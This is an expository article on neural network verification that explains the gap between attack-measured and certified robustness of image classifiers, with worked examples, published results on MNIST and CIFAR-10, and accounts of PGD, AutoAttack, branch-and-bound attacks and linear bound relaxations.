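# The gap between attack-measured and certified robustness as a measure of progress in neural network verification

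## Two measurements of robustness and the distance between them

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained neural network behaves as specified on every input in some region. Its most studied question is whether an image classifier's answer can change when someone alters every pixel of a picture by a barely visible amount. Researchers can rarely work out the exact share of a test set that is safe from such changes, so they report an upper and a lower bound. For the upper bound, they attack the network and count the images it still classifies correctly. For the lower bound, they count the images for which a program called a verifier can prove that no attack would succeed. Only part of the gap between the two bounds measures how good verifiers have become, although people often read the whole gap that way. The size of that part is usually unknown.

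### What a robustness claim covers

An adversarial example is an ordinary input changed so slightly that a person would think nothing of it, but the classifier gets it wrong. Researchers limit the change by choosing a distance measure and allowing every input within a radius ε of the original image x. The set of allowed inputs is called the perturbation ball.

A robustness radius is almost meaningless without its norm, the measure of distance used, and two norms matter here. The largest-change distance (ℓ∞) depends only on the pixel that changed most. An image x′ lies in the ball of radius ε around x if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, so all the pixels may change by ε at once. The Euclidean distance (ℓ2) is the square root of the summed squared changes, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others. For an input with two pixels, the ℓ∞ ball is a square and the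 ℓ2 ball is a circle, as *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), illustrates. The two shapes differ much more when there are more pixels. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Euclidean distance from the centre of the ℓ∞ ball to a corner is √n times the radius, where n is the number of pixel values. For a 28-by-28 digit from MNIST, the standard test set of handwritten numerals, that factor is 28.

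*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) defines a network as robust at x if the correct label scores higher than every other label at all points in the ball around x. A single counterexample refutes this claim, so even a million failed attacks do not prove it while other points remain unchecked. Checking every point individually is infeasible even for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs with 3,072 pixel values each. If each value can change by at most 8/255, it can take up to 17 whole-number levels, which allows up to about 10^3,780 different images around one photograph. Proofs usually also cover the continuum of points between those images.

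### R, A and V

For a given network, set of test inputs and ball of allowed perturbations, true robust accuracy, R, is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation in the ball. Attack accuracy, A, is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a given attack finds no adversarial example. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient to increase the network's error while staying inside the ball. Certified accuracy, V, is the share that a verifier proves robust.

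R cannot exceed A. The ball around a robust input contains no adversarial example, so no attack can find one there, and every input that counts towards R counts towards A too. V cannot exceed R provided that the verifier is sound, meaning that it never declares an input robust when it is not. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, set out the same interval, with the certified figure as its floor and the attack figure as its ceiling. The width of the interval is the gap, and it splits in two:

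A − V = (A − R) + (R − V)

The first bracket, the attack part, covers inputs that have an adversarial example the attack missed. The second, the verifier part, covers robust inputs that the verifier did not prove robust. Measuring either bracket alone requires knowing R, but measuring their sum does not.

Soundness also gives the gap a concrete meaning. No input can be both broken and proved, so each correctly classified input is broken, proved or neither. A counts the proved inputs and the "neither" inputs, V counts only the proved ones, and subtraction leaves the "neither" inputs. The gap is the share of inputs that nobody has settled. (If the verifier is unsound, an input can be both, and each such input makes the gap look smaller than the unsettled share.)

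A verifier can also be complete, meaning it would settle every input given unlimited time. When a complete verifier finishes and reports failure, an adversarial example exists. When an incomplete verifier reports failure, Li and colleagues note, the input may be vulnerable or the method may be too loose, because incomplete verifiers analyze a larger, simpler set than the outputs the network can produce. Given unlimited time, a sound and complete verifier would close the gap by raising V to R and exposing every adversarial example that the attack missed.

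In practice, verifiers run under a time limit, which makes a complete verifier behave like an incomplete one, as Tjeng and colleagues say of their own tool. It may not even be stronger than an incomplete verifier. On one MNIST network, their verifier reached its 1,200-second limit on 372 digits that another group's incomplete verifier had proved robust.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier gets 150 of 200 test images right. An attack breaks 60 of the 150, and a sound verifier proves 70 robust, leaving 20 undecided. Attack-measured robustness A is 90/200, or 45%, and certified robustness V is 70/200, or 35%. The gap is 10 points, and the true robustness R lies anywhere from 35% to 45%, depending on how many of the 20 undecided images are robust.

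| The 20 unresolved images | R | Attack part | Verifier part | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All have an adversarial example | 35% | 10 points | 0 | Finding the missed examples |
| All are robust | 45% | 0 | 10 points | Tighter proofs or more time |
| 8 have one, 12 are robust | 41% | 4 points | 6 points | Both |

If all 20 inputs are vulnerable, the verifier has already proved everything it could, and the 10-point gap is due to the attack missing adversarial examples. If all 20 are robust, the gap is due to the verifier, but it still matters why the proofs failed. An incomplete method whose bounds are too loose may gain nothing from extra hours, while a complete verifier that ran out of time might finish.

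The mixed case can mislead anyone tracking progress. Suppose that a year later somebody runs a stronger attack and breaks the 8 vulnerable images. A falls to 41% and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, but V stays the same. On a chart of gaps over time, this would look like an advance in verification.

R is rarely known, but Tjeng and colleagues found it for a few MNIST networks because their verifier settled every test digit. For one of these, at a largest-change radius of 0.1, PGD gave A = 95.89%, the best earlier proofs gave V = 94.18%, and the exact figure was R = 95.62%. The attack therefore accounted for 0.27 points of the 1.71-point gap, and the earlier proofs for 1.44. For a network of the same architecture built to withstand a radius of 0.4, and tested at that radius, the gap was 23.27 points, of which the attack accounted for 9.76. The attack's share of the gap was thus about 16%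 for the first network and 42% for the second, and it cannot be worked out from A and V alone.

V also depends on the choice of verifier. Maleki and Adibi describe an MNIST network with an upper bound of 48% on its robust accuracy. A verifier that needs little compute certified 14% of the inputs, one that needs more certified 22%, and running the second on the inputs the first had not certified brought the total to 36%. The gap is therefore 34, 26 or 12 points, even though the network's true robustness is the same in each case.

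### Three quantities that go by one name

So far, "gap" has meant the difference between two accuracies. Papers also use the word for two other things, and none of the three can be converted into another.

One gap is in the classification margin. For an image and a wrong class j, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of class j. The worst-case margin is the smallest value this takes anywhere in the perturbation ball, and the image is robust if that value is positive for every j. Each perturbed image that an attack tries gives an upper bound on the worst-case margin, and a verifier gives a lower bound. The distance between the bounds, measured in units of score, can be large even when the accuracy gap is zero, because accuracy depends only on the sign of each bound. For example, if the true worst-case margin is 3.0 and the verifier proves a lower bound of 0.2, the bound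 is very loose but the image still counts as proved. A lower bound of −0.05 on a true margin of 0.1 is tight, but it leaves the image unproved.

Chiu and colleagues report both an accuracy gap and a margin gap. For their largest network, tested on 200 CIFAR-10 images with a Euclidean radius of 8/255, 72.5% of the images withstood PGD and the verifier proved 63.5% robust, an accuracy gap of 9 points. They also plot average margin bounds against the radius, over 90 cases (ten images with nine wrong classes each). Such plots need careful reading at large radii. Chiu and Zhang (2022), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, argue that a lower bound needs to be tight only while the attack's upper bound is still positive, because after that the attack has succeeded and there is nothing left to prove. The attack's upper bound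 can also be loose. *E-Globe* (2026) reports that on 100 CIFAR-10 images PGD's margin bound was often off by more than 0.2, while a slower optimiser stayed within 0.005.

The other gap is in radius, with no ε fixed in advance. It concerns the distance from each image to its nearest adversarial example. The distance to the closest adversarial example an attack finds is an upper bound, and the largest radius a verifier can prove is a lower bound. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) compared the two on ten MNIST images. For networks without certified training, the attack's radius was 1.5 to 5 times the proved one, a ratio that has no fixed equivalent in percentage points.

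If an attack breaks an image at a radius of 0.10 and a verifier proves it robust up to 0.04, the image counts as proved in a test at ε = 0.03, unresolved at 0.07 and broken at 0.12. The accuracy gap at a given ε is the share of images that are unresolved, meaning that ε lies between their two radii. A network with very large radius gaps can therefore show almost no accuracy gap if the testers choose an ε so small that nearly every image is proved or so large that nearly every image is broken.

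### One network or two

A − V compares two measurements of the same network. Subtracting the highest certified accuracy in published rankings from the highest attack accuracy usually compares different networks, because the two records come from different kinds of training. Adversarial training, which uses inputs perturbed by an attack, is meant to make a network robust against existing attacks. Certified training is meant to make robustness provable, so it minimises a provable bound on the worst-case loss, or an approximation to it.

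Take two invented networks. P, adversarially trained, has A = 70% and V = 5%. Q, from certified training, has A = 42% and V = 40%. Their own gaps are 65 points and 2 points. The best-against-best gap is 70 − 40 = 30 points, which describes neither of them. It also splits differently:

A(P) − V(Q) = [A(P) − R(P)] + [R(P) − R(Q)] + [R(Q) − V(Q)]

The middle term is a real difference in robustness between two networks and is not due to the attack or the verifier. The total is also no longer the share of unresolved inputs. A better verifier could still shrink the total by proving more of Q's inputs robust, but by at most 2 points, since V(Q) cannot exceed A(Q). To shrink it further, the verifier would have to prove enough of P's inputs robust that P replaced Q as the network with the highest certified robustness.

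### Why nobody simply computes R

Most of the theory concerns networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that deciding whether an adversarial example exists for such a classifier is NP-complete, and that ruling one out is coNP-complete. Their proof constructs a ReLU network that computes a given logical formula, so that attacking the network amounts to satisfying the formula. Running the network once is enough to check an adversarial example, but nobody knows of comparably short evidence that can show in every case that none exists. No one has an algorithm for either task whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network, and finding one would settle the P versus NP question.

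Restricting the problem does not help much. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification stays coNP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output. Limiting the number of input dimensions does not remove the difficulty either. A ReLU network is linear on each of many small regions, so one can verify it by brute force, region by region, in time that grows like n to the power (ℓ − 1)d for ℓ layers, n units and d inputs. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that this running time is essentially the best possible in the worst case, under a standard complexity assumption. For approximation, Li and colleagues cite a result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to prove even a constant fraction of the true radius.

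Unless P = NP, a verifier that is always sound and always fast must therefore leave some robust inputs unproved on some networks. The theorems do not show that the networks people train, or the images they test, are among the hard cases. Marro and Lombardi say they chose their networks without considering how likely they are to arise. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that the worst-case hardness survives small random noise in every weight, so it does not depend on exact coincidences among the weights. Soltanalian adds that this is not a claim about typical trained networks.

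Verification times measured on trained networks vary a great deal. The verifier of Tjeng and colleagues took an average of 3.5 seconds per digit for a network from certified training and 136 seconds for an adversarially trained network with the same architecture of 4,804 ReLU units. About 121 units per digit could be either on or off within the perturbation ball in the first network, compared with about 546 in the second. A third network, also from certified training but ten times as large, took 46 seconds.

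## How close attacks come to the true figure

Because exact verification is slow, most papers that need a single number for robustness use attack accuracy. Using A in place of R overstates robustness by the attack part of the gap, A − R. Researchers have measured this error exactly or nearly exactly on a few small networks, where it ranges from zero to almost ten percentage points, depending on the attack and the network.

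### Projected gradient descent, step by step

PGD turns the attack into an optimisation problem. A loss function measures how badly the network does on an image, given the correct label. Training changes the network's weights to lower the loss. PGD leaves the weights alone and changes the pixels to raise it. For a largest-change ball of radius ε around an image x, it works like this:

1. Start from a random point in the ball.
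2. Compute the loss L there and its gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed amount α, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the ball. Any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value returns to the nearest allowed value, and so does any pixel outside the valid brightness range.
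5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, or until the network gets the image wrong.
6. If the network still gets it right, restart from another random point.

One step is xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ))), where Π is the projection. With a radius of 0.03, a pixel whose original value is 0.50 can rise to at most 0.53. If it starts at 0.51, the step size α is 0.01 and the gradient stays positive, it moves to 0.52 and then 0.53. The next step would take it to 0.54, but the projection returns it to 0.53.

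Restarts matter because PGD's end point depends on its starting point. Tjeng and colleagues explain that PGD succeeds only if it starts in the "basin of attraction" of an adversarial example, the region from which its steps lead to that example. If the basins fill a share p of the ball, k independent restarts all miss with probability (1 − p)^k. With 500 restarts, PGD misses a basin that fills 1% of the ball less than 1% of the time, but it misses one that fills 0.01% of the ball about 95% of the time.

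### Why PGD misses adversarial examples

The simplest reason an attack misses an adversarial example is that it gets stuck at a local optimum. PGD can reach a point where every small step lowers the loss, although the network still classifies the image correctly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* that even an impractically large number of steps or samples would not guarantee success, because the space of possible images has so many dimensions.

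A badly chosen loss can also stop the attack. The usual choice, cross-entropy, depends on the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, and it becomes almost flat when the network is very confident. For example, multiplying all the weights and biases in the last layer by a thousand keeps the ranking of the classes the same for every image, so R does not change. But it pushes the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient can round to zero, and PGD stops moving. A loss built on the difference between two class scores avoids this problem. Attacking each wrong class separately also helps, since the class that looks closest at the start may not be the one that the attack can reach.

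Masked gradients are a more general version of the same problem. The network has adversarial examples, but its gradients don't help an attack find them. For example, suppose a network first rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. But a change large enough to push some pixels to the next level may still change the network's answer. PGD can therefore give an A close to the ordinary accuracy even if R is near zero.

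Later attacks have broken published defences often enough to make researchers suspicious of new ones. Marro and Lombardi list examples, including defensive distillation (which trains a network on another network's output probabilities), several programs meant to detect adversarial examples, and ensembles of weak defences. The first tests overestimated these networks' robustness because they used the wrong attacks.

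### What AutoAttack adds

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 to make such mistakes harder. It runs four attacks and counts an image as surviving only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, so a researcher cannot weaken them by choosing a poor one. One of these uses a loss that stays the same when the last layer is multiplied by a constant. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the network's answer. The fourth, Square, uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not weaken it. It alters random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error.

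Two CIFAR-10 networks show how much a stronger set of attacks can gain over plain PGD. Both come from certified training. Tjeng and colleagues attacked them with PGD, and Zhang and colleagues later attacked the same two with AutoAttack plus two improved versions of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts. On the smaller network, at a radius of 2/255, plain PGD had put the error at 48.23%. The stronger set put it at 49.85%, and a verifier proved every remaining image robust, so 49.85% is the exact figure. Plain PGD had therefore missed 1.62 points and the stronger set missed nothing. On the larger network, at 8/255, the error rose from 76.52% to 77.56%, with one image in 10,000 left unresolved. (The published totals do not separate AutoAttack's contribution from that of the two PGD variants.)

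For these two networks, at least, attack accuracy can stand in for R. Establishing this required a verifier, though, and certified training had made the networks easy to verify.

### PGD against exact error on MNIST

Tjeng and colleagues provide the cleanest measurement of what plain PGD misses. Their verifier encodes the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, each ReLU that could be off or on within the perturbation ball has a variable that is 0 or 1. For four networks with the same architecture, the verifier determined whether any perturbation in the ball causes a misclassification for each of the 10,000 test digits. Each network had certified training for a particular radius and was tested at that radius.

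| Radius | Error with no attack | Error found by PGD | Exact error | Attack part of the gap | Share of breakable digits that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 0.27 points | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 1.14 points | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 3.09 points | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 9.76 points | 43% |

The last column leaves out digits that the network gets wrong without any attack. Both measurements count those digits as errors, so including them would make PGD's figure look closer to the true one. At 0.4, the network had 2,285 correctly classified digits that an attack could break, and PGD failed to break 976 of them.

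The attack part of the gap grows about 36-fold from the first row to the last, but the radius is not the only thing that changes. Each row describes a different network, and training for a larger radius also produces a less accurate one. Other results from the same experiments show how much the network matters. At a radius of 0.1, where PGD missed 0.27 points on the network in the table, it missed 0.71 points on an adversarially trained network with two hidden layers. On a network with a single hidden layer, from a different kind of certified training, it missed at least 2.85 points. (The true figure for that last network could be much higher, since the verifier ran out of time on many digits.)

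The best earlier proofs certified accuracies of 82.50% at radius 0.2 and 64.97% at radius 0.3. With those proofs, the attack accounted for 14% of the gap at 0.2 and 25% at 0.3.

To see which digits PGD missed, Tjeng and colleagues then sorted the breakable digits by distance to the nearest adversarial example and ran PGD once on each from a random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when that distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε. This fits the basin argument. If the nearest adversarial example lies just inside the edge of the ball, the adversarial region probably occupies very little of the ball, and few starting points lead there. At a given distance well inside the ball, PGD also did better against networks trained for smaller radii.

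They concluded from this that someone could train a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the tested radius, and that the network would appear robust when tested with PGD even though it wasn't.

### A small error in distance can be a large error in accuracy

Marro and Lombardi's experiment looks much more favourable to attacks. They estimated each image's distance to its nearest adversarial example using attacks, rather than testing a fixed radius, and compared that estimate with the true distance. For the estimate, they ran seven methods on every image, including PGD and one that added random noise, and kept the closest adversarial example that any of them found. They then computed the exact distance with Tjeng and colleagues' verifier.

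The test covered 18 small networks, with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On average the pool overestimated the distance by 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10. A configuration that needed less computation, about eight hours on one desktop computer, was practically as accurate, with errors of 4.65% and 2.04%. The errors were also so regular that a straight line predicted the true distance from the attack's distance with an average R-squared of at least 0.99, where 1 would be perfect prediction. Marro and Lombardi published the adversarial examples, both exact and approximate, as a dataset called UG100, which others can use to test new attacks.

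Pooling the attacks accounts for much of this accuracy. PGD alone, with the compute-intensive settings, overestimated the distance by 11% on MNIST and 19% on CIFAR-10. The attacks evidently fail on different inputs. The full pool's accuracy still varied by network, and its average overestimate was 8.76% on one adversarially trained MNIST network.

A 4% error in distance sounds like a 4% error in robustness, but it isn't one. Write F(d) for the share of test images with an adversarial example within distance d (counting misclassified images as distance zero), and suppose that the attack overestimates every distance by exactly 4%. At a fixed radius ε, it then misses every image whose true distance lies between ε/1.04 and ε, so

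A − R = F(ε) − F(ε/1.04)

For ε = 0.1, that band runs from about 0.096 to 0.1. If the true distances are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, about 1.9% of the images fall inside it, so the attack part of the gap is 1.9 points. If 20% of the images fall inside it, the attack part is 20 points, with the same 4% error in distance. The overestimate varies from image to image, so the formula is only a guide, but the average error in distance is not enough to determine which case applies. Some crowding near ε seems plausible for a network trained to withstand exactly that radius, because training pushes the nearest adversarial examples outwards but has little incentive built in to push them further once they are past ε.

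The same caution applies to another of their results. For 98.4% of the CIFAR-10 images, the pool's distance was within 1/255 of the true one. That is the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image can record, but it is half of 2/255, a radius at which researchers often test CIFAR-10 networks.

Since the errors are so regular, one could try to correct for them. Marro and Lombardi fitted a correction meant to overstate the true distance for only 1% of images and tested it on held-out images. On MNIST, with the compute-heavy attack settings, it overstated the distance for 0.99% to 1.22% of them, depending on the network. This suggests that one could estimate R quite well for a network of this kind without computing the exact distance for every image. But fitting the correction requires exact distances for a sample of images on that network, and nobody has these for a large network.

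The choice of networks and images may also make the result look somewhat better than it is in general. Marro and Lombardi spent about four months finding architectures and training settings that gave reasonable accuracy and that the exact solver could handle. They also excluded images for which the solver did not find the exact distance, on average 12% of the MNIST images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images. For one CIFAR-10 architecture, they excluded over 40% under both standard and adversarial training. These images were the hardest for the exact solver, and the experiment cannot show whether attacks do just as well on them.

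### Attacks that search the network's units

PGD searches among images, but an attacker can also search among the patterns of on and off units in a ReLU network. The network is linear wherever no unit switches, so finding the worst image for a fixed pattern is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, proposed an early attack of this kind, which optimises directly over the linear regions. They argued that relying on the network's geometry makes the attack less susceptible to defences that target the network's "functional properties". The search is difficult because the number of patterns can reach 2^N for N units that can switch.

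*E-Globe* avoids listing the patterns by writing the input of each such unit as p − q, where p and q are nonnegative and their product must be zero. This makes p equal to the input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, which is exactly the unit's output, so the formulation does not approximate the network. A general-purpose nonlinear solver then minimizes the classification margin. It may stop at a local optimum, as PGD does, but its answer always corresponds to a real image, so it gives a valid upper bound on the worst-case margin.

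The slower optimiser in *E-Globe* came much closer than PGD to the true margin on 100 CIFAR-10 images. On a network with 512 hidden units, its average error was 0.003 at a radius of 0.03 and 0.0005 at 0.01, against 0.204 and 0.17 for PGD. This difference is a poor measure of how inaccurate attacks are, because the comparison puts PGD at a disadvantage. PGD ran for an average of 0.002 seconds, with unreported settings. When it found no adversarial example, the paper treats it as having produced no bound, although every image that PGD tries gives a valid one. More importantly, *E-Globe* compares margins and does not report how many images had adversarial examples that the optimiser found and PGD missed.

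Zhang and colleagues do count images. Their method, BaB-Attack, adapts branch and bound from verifiers. It splits an undecided unit into its on and off cases and computes a lower bound on the margin in each. If the bound is positive, that case contains no adversarial example and the search can drop it. A verifier normally splits the case with the worst bound next, which produces a wide, shallow tree. An attack has to reach the bottom of the tree, where every unit is set to on or off, so BaB-Attack goes deep quickly. It splits several units at a time, keeps a limited number of cases, prioritises those with the most negative bounds, and uses a mixed-integer solver on the smaller problems that remain.

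The program also keeps a pool of PGD's near misses, altered images that the network only just classifies correctly. If a unit is on in almost all of these images, or off in almost all of them, the search fixes it in that state. A second search starts from the best near misses and frees the units whose states differ among them, so that the solver can look for a better combination.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on six adversarially trained networks, using all 10,000 test images for each. They first ran AutoAttack and the two heavy versions of PGD, then a leading verifier called α,β-CROWN. The images that none of these methods resolved make up the gap between attack-measured and certified robustness, and the researchers ran BaB-Attack only on those, for up to an hour each.

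| Network | Radius | Certified accuracy V | Unresolved images | Broken by BaB-Attack | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 0.3 | 81.71% | 47 | 20 | 0.47 points | 0.27 points |
| MNIST B | 0.3 | 67.46% | 616 | 32 | 6.16 points | 5.84 points |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2/255 | 47.48% | 151 | 3 | 1.51 points | 1.48 points |
| CIFAR-10 D | 2/255 | 49.65% | 265 | 1 | 2.65 points | 2.64 points |
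| CIFAR-10 E | 2/255 | 44.35% | 914 | 6 | 9.14 points | 9.08 points |
| CIFAR-10 F | 2/255 | 9.00% | 1,207 | 26 | 12.07 points | 11.81 points |

On MNIST A, the attack narrowed the gap by 43%, even though the verifier proved no additional images robust. On the other five networks, the same attack barely changed the gap.

Zhang and colleagues ran six more ordinary attacks on the 3,200 unresolved images, and these broke very few. AutoAttack broke 2 with more compute-intensive settings, and Square broke 7 when run for longer than usual, whereas BaB-Attack broke 88.

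### Are attacks nearly exact?

People who work on attacks and verifiers often treat a strong attack's figure as practically equal to R. Decent evidence supports this on small networks. On the two CIFAR-10 networks from certified training, strong attacks missed at most one vulnerable image. On MNIST A, they missed between 20 and 47 of the 10,000 images. The much more computationally intensive search broke fewer than 3% of the images that the strong attacks had left unresolved.

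Plain PGD is still unreliable, since its estimate was 9.76 points off the true figure on one of the MNIST networks. These results also don't cover networks with masked gradients, where even a good collection of attacks might all fail together.

The 3,112 images that BaB-Attack did not break are harder to interpret. Its failure is some evidence that they are robust, but how much depends on how often it fails on images that do have adversarial examples, and nobody knows that rate for these networks. Searching every pattern would settle the question, but Zhang and colleagues say that this often takes an infeasible amount of time and memory, so they stop early. Network F's true robust accuracy, for example, lies between 9.00% and 20.81%. If strong attacks are nearly exact there too, it is close to the upper end, and almost the whole gap comes from the verifier failing to certify robust images.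 But the data are also compatible with a much lower figure.

An exact check would need an adversarial example or a proof of robustness for every image, and large networks lack the proofs. Even on the network with 512 hidden units in *E-Globe*'s tests, many exact-solver runs hit a limit of 2,500 seconds. BaB-Attack does not solve this problem, since its designers did not intend it for large vision models that verifiers cannot handle. The only general guarantee available is that the attack's error, A − R, cannot exceed the gap, A − V. A small gap therefore shows that the attack was accurate, but a large one does not show whether it was. Benchmark designers can plant an adversarial example in a network and see whether attacks find it, but a planted example need not resemble those that training leaves behind.

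For large networks, then, we are extrapolating from small ones when we assume that attacks come close to the true figure. This is a reasonable guess when several different attacks agree and more computing time no longer lowers A. But agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most attacks follow gradients through the same network and can fail on the same inputs.

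## Why verifiers prove less than is true

The verifier part of the gap, R − V, comes mostly from the approximations that make proofs fast. A verifier covers every image in the perturbation ball at once by using a relaxation, a simpler set that contains every output the network can produce for those images, plus some that it cannot. If any of the extra outputs is a misclassification, the proof fails even if the network is robust.

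### The triangle around one unit

Between its ReLU units, a network only multiplies by weights and adds constants, which a verifier can handle exactly. The trouble starts at the units. Let z be the number that enters a unit and h = max(0, z) the number that leaves it, and suppose the verifier has already shown that z stays between l and u for every image in the ball. If l ≥ 0, the unit is always on and h = z. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and h = 0. Both cases are linear. If l < 0 < u, the unit is unstable, and the graph of h against z has a bend at zero. The smallest convex set that contains the bent line is a triangle with three sides:

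h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

This is the triangle relaxation. The first two sides follow the bent line, and the third joins its two ends. With l = −1 and u = 3, a unit that receives z = 0 outputs 0, but the triangle allows any value from 0 to 0.75. The area of the triangle is u|l|/2, so halving both bounds reduces the area by three quarters. This is why much of the work in verification goes into finding tight values of l and u for units deep inside the network.

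### A proof by hand

Suppose a toy network has one input x, between −2 and 2, and two units, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x + 1). Its classification margin is m = 1.2 + a − b. When x is above 0, both units are on and m = 0.2. When x is between −1 and 0, only b is on and m = 0.2 − x, which is at least 0.2. When x is below −1, both units are off and m = 1.2. The margin is never less than 0.2, so the network is robust, and a verifier should be able to prove it.

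Interval bounds give 0 ≤ a ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ b ≤ 3, so they guarantee only that the margin is at least 1.2 + 0 − 3 = −1.8, which is far too low to prove robustness. No input has that margin, because it would need both a = 0, which requires x ≤ 0, and b = 3, which requires x = 2.

The triangles do better because they keep track of x. The number entering b lies between −1 and 3, so b ≤ 0.75(x + 2). For a, the lower sides give a ≥ 0 and a ≥ x. Together these yield

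m ≥ 1.2 + max(0, x) − 0.75x − 1.5

The right-hand side is lowest at x = 0, where it equals −0.3. This bound is much closer to the true minimum but still negative, so it does not prove robustness. The relaxation allows b = 1.5 at x = 0, where the actual value is 1.

The verifier now splits b into its two cases. If b is off, then b = 0 and m = 1.2 + a, which is at least 1.2. If b is on, then b = x + 1 and m = 0.2 + (a − x), which is at least 0.2 because a ≥ x. m is positive in both cases, which completes the proof. Unit a stays relaxed throughout, so the verifier did not have to split every unstable unit.

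### Interval and linear bound propagation

Interval propagation starts from the lowest and highest value of each pixel and computes the lowest and highest value of each unit, layer by layer. If W⁺ holds the positive weights of a layer and W⁻ the negative ones, the bounds on the numbers that enter the next units are

l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + bias, u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + bias

The ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero. This method takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once. But it ignores how units depend on each other and assumes they can all take their worst values at once, as in the toy network. The resulting ranges are too wide, and the next layer widens them further.

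Linear bound propagation keeps a formula in place of a pair of numbers. The standard version is CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, describe as a backward pass through the network:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each unstable unit by a line. If its weight in the sum is negative, use the top side of the triangle. If the weight is positive, use a line h ≥ αz, which lies below the ReLU for any slope α from 0 to 1.
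3. Substitute the layer's weights, which turns the sum into one over the previous layer's outputs.
4. Repeat until only the input pixels remain.

The result is a single linear function g·x + c that lies below the margin everywhere in the ball. If the ball allows each input coordinate to change by at most ε from x₀, the function's minimum over the ball is g·x₀ + c − ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's coefficients. The method also needs the bounds l and u for every hidden unit, which it can find by treating each unit in turn as the output.

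The choice of slope can change the bound considerably. In the toy network, a has a positive weight and b a negative one, so the bound becomes m ≥ −0.3 + (α − 0.75)x. Its minimum is −1.8 with α = 0, which is no better than the interval bound. The minimum rises to −0.8 with α = 1 and to −0.3 with α = 0.75. CROWN picks its slopes by a fixed rule, while α-CROWN searches for better ones by gradient ascent. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time without losing soundness. Both methods run well on graphics processors and scale to networks with millions of units.

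Their limit is the triangle. No slope lifts the toy bound above −0.3.

### Linear programming and the convex relaxation barrier

A linear-programming solver can use all three sides of every triangle at once, whereas CROWN can use only one line below and one above. Given the weights, the ball and the values of l and u, the solver returns the lowest margin that the triangles allow. Wang and colleagues proved that α-CROWN with the best slopes reaches this same minimum, provided that l and u stay fixed. α-CROWN can also re-optimise l and u, which can give a higher bound. It can therefore approach the solver's bound on a graphics processor faster than the solver can compute it.

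Salman and colleagues studied how tight the triangle relaxation's bounds can be. They first proved that a large family of verifiers, including CROWN, cannot beat the bound obtained by giving each unit's activation its tightest convex relaxation. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It also applies to verifiers that solve the dual, a companion problem whose solutions also give valid bounds. To measure this limit, they solved linear programs to find the tightest l and u that the triangles allow for every hidden unit, then one more for every wrong class to bound the margin. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time, spread over a cluster of 1,000 machines.

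They compared this best relaxation with a fast single-pass bound from the same family, with PGD, and with the exact solver of Tjeng and colleagues, which they ran for up to an hour per problem. The table shows five results, converted from error rates to accuracies, for a small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units each.

| Training | Radius | Attack accuracy A | True accuracy R | V, cheap bound | V, best relaxation | Share of the gap remaining |
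|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.05 | 93.94% | 88.62–93.89% | 66.91% | 76.71% | 64% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 84.14% | 65.63–83.75% | 28.66% | 38.41% | 82% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 79.63% | 51.33–79.57% | 24.15% | 34.30% | 82% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 86.61% | 85.55% | 81.68% | 82.76% | 78% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 42.71% | 40.15% | 33.15% | 39.83% | 30% |

Where R is a range, the exact solver ran out of time on some digits. For the adversarially trained network at radius 0.1, the best relaxation closed only 9.75 points of a 55.48-point gap. The exact solver proved 65.63% of the digits robust, so at least 27% of the digits were robust but left unproved by the best relaxation. PGD missing adversarial examples could explain some of the rest of the remaining gap.

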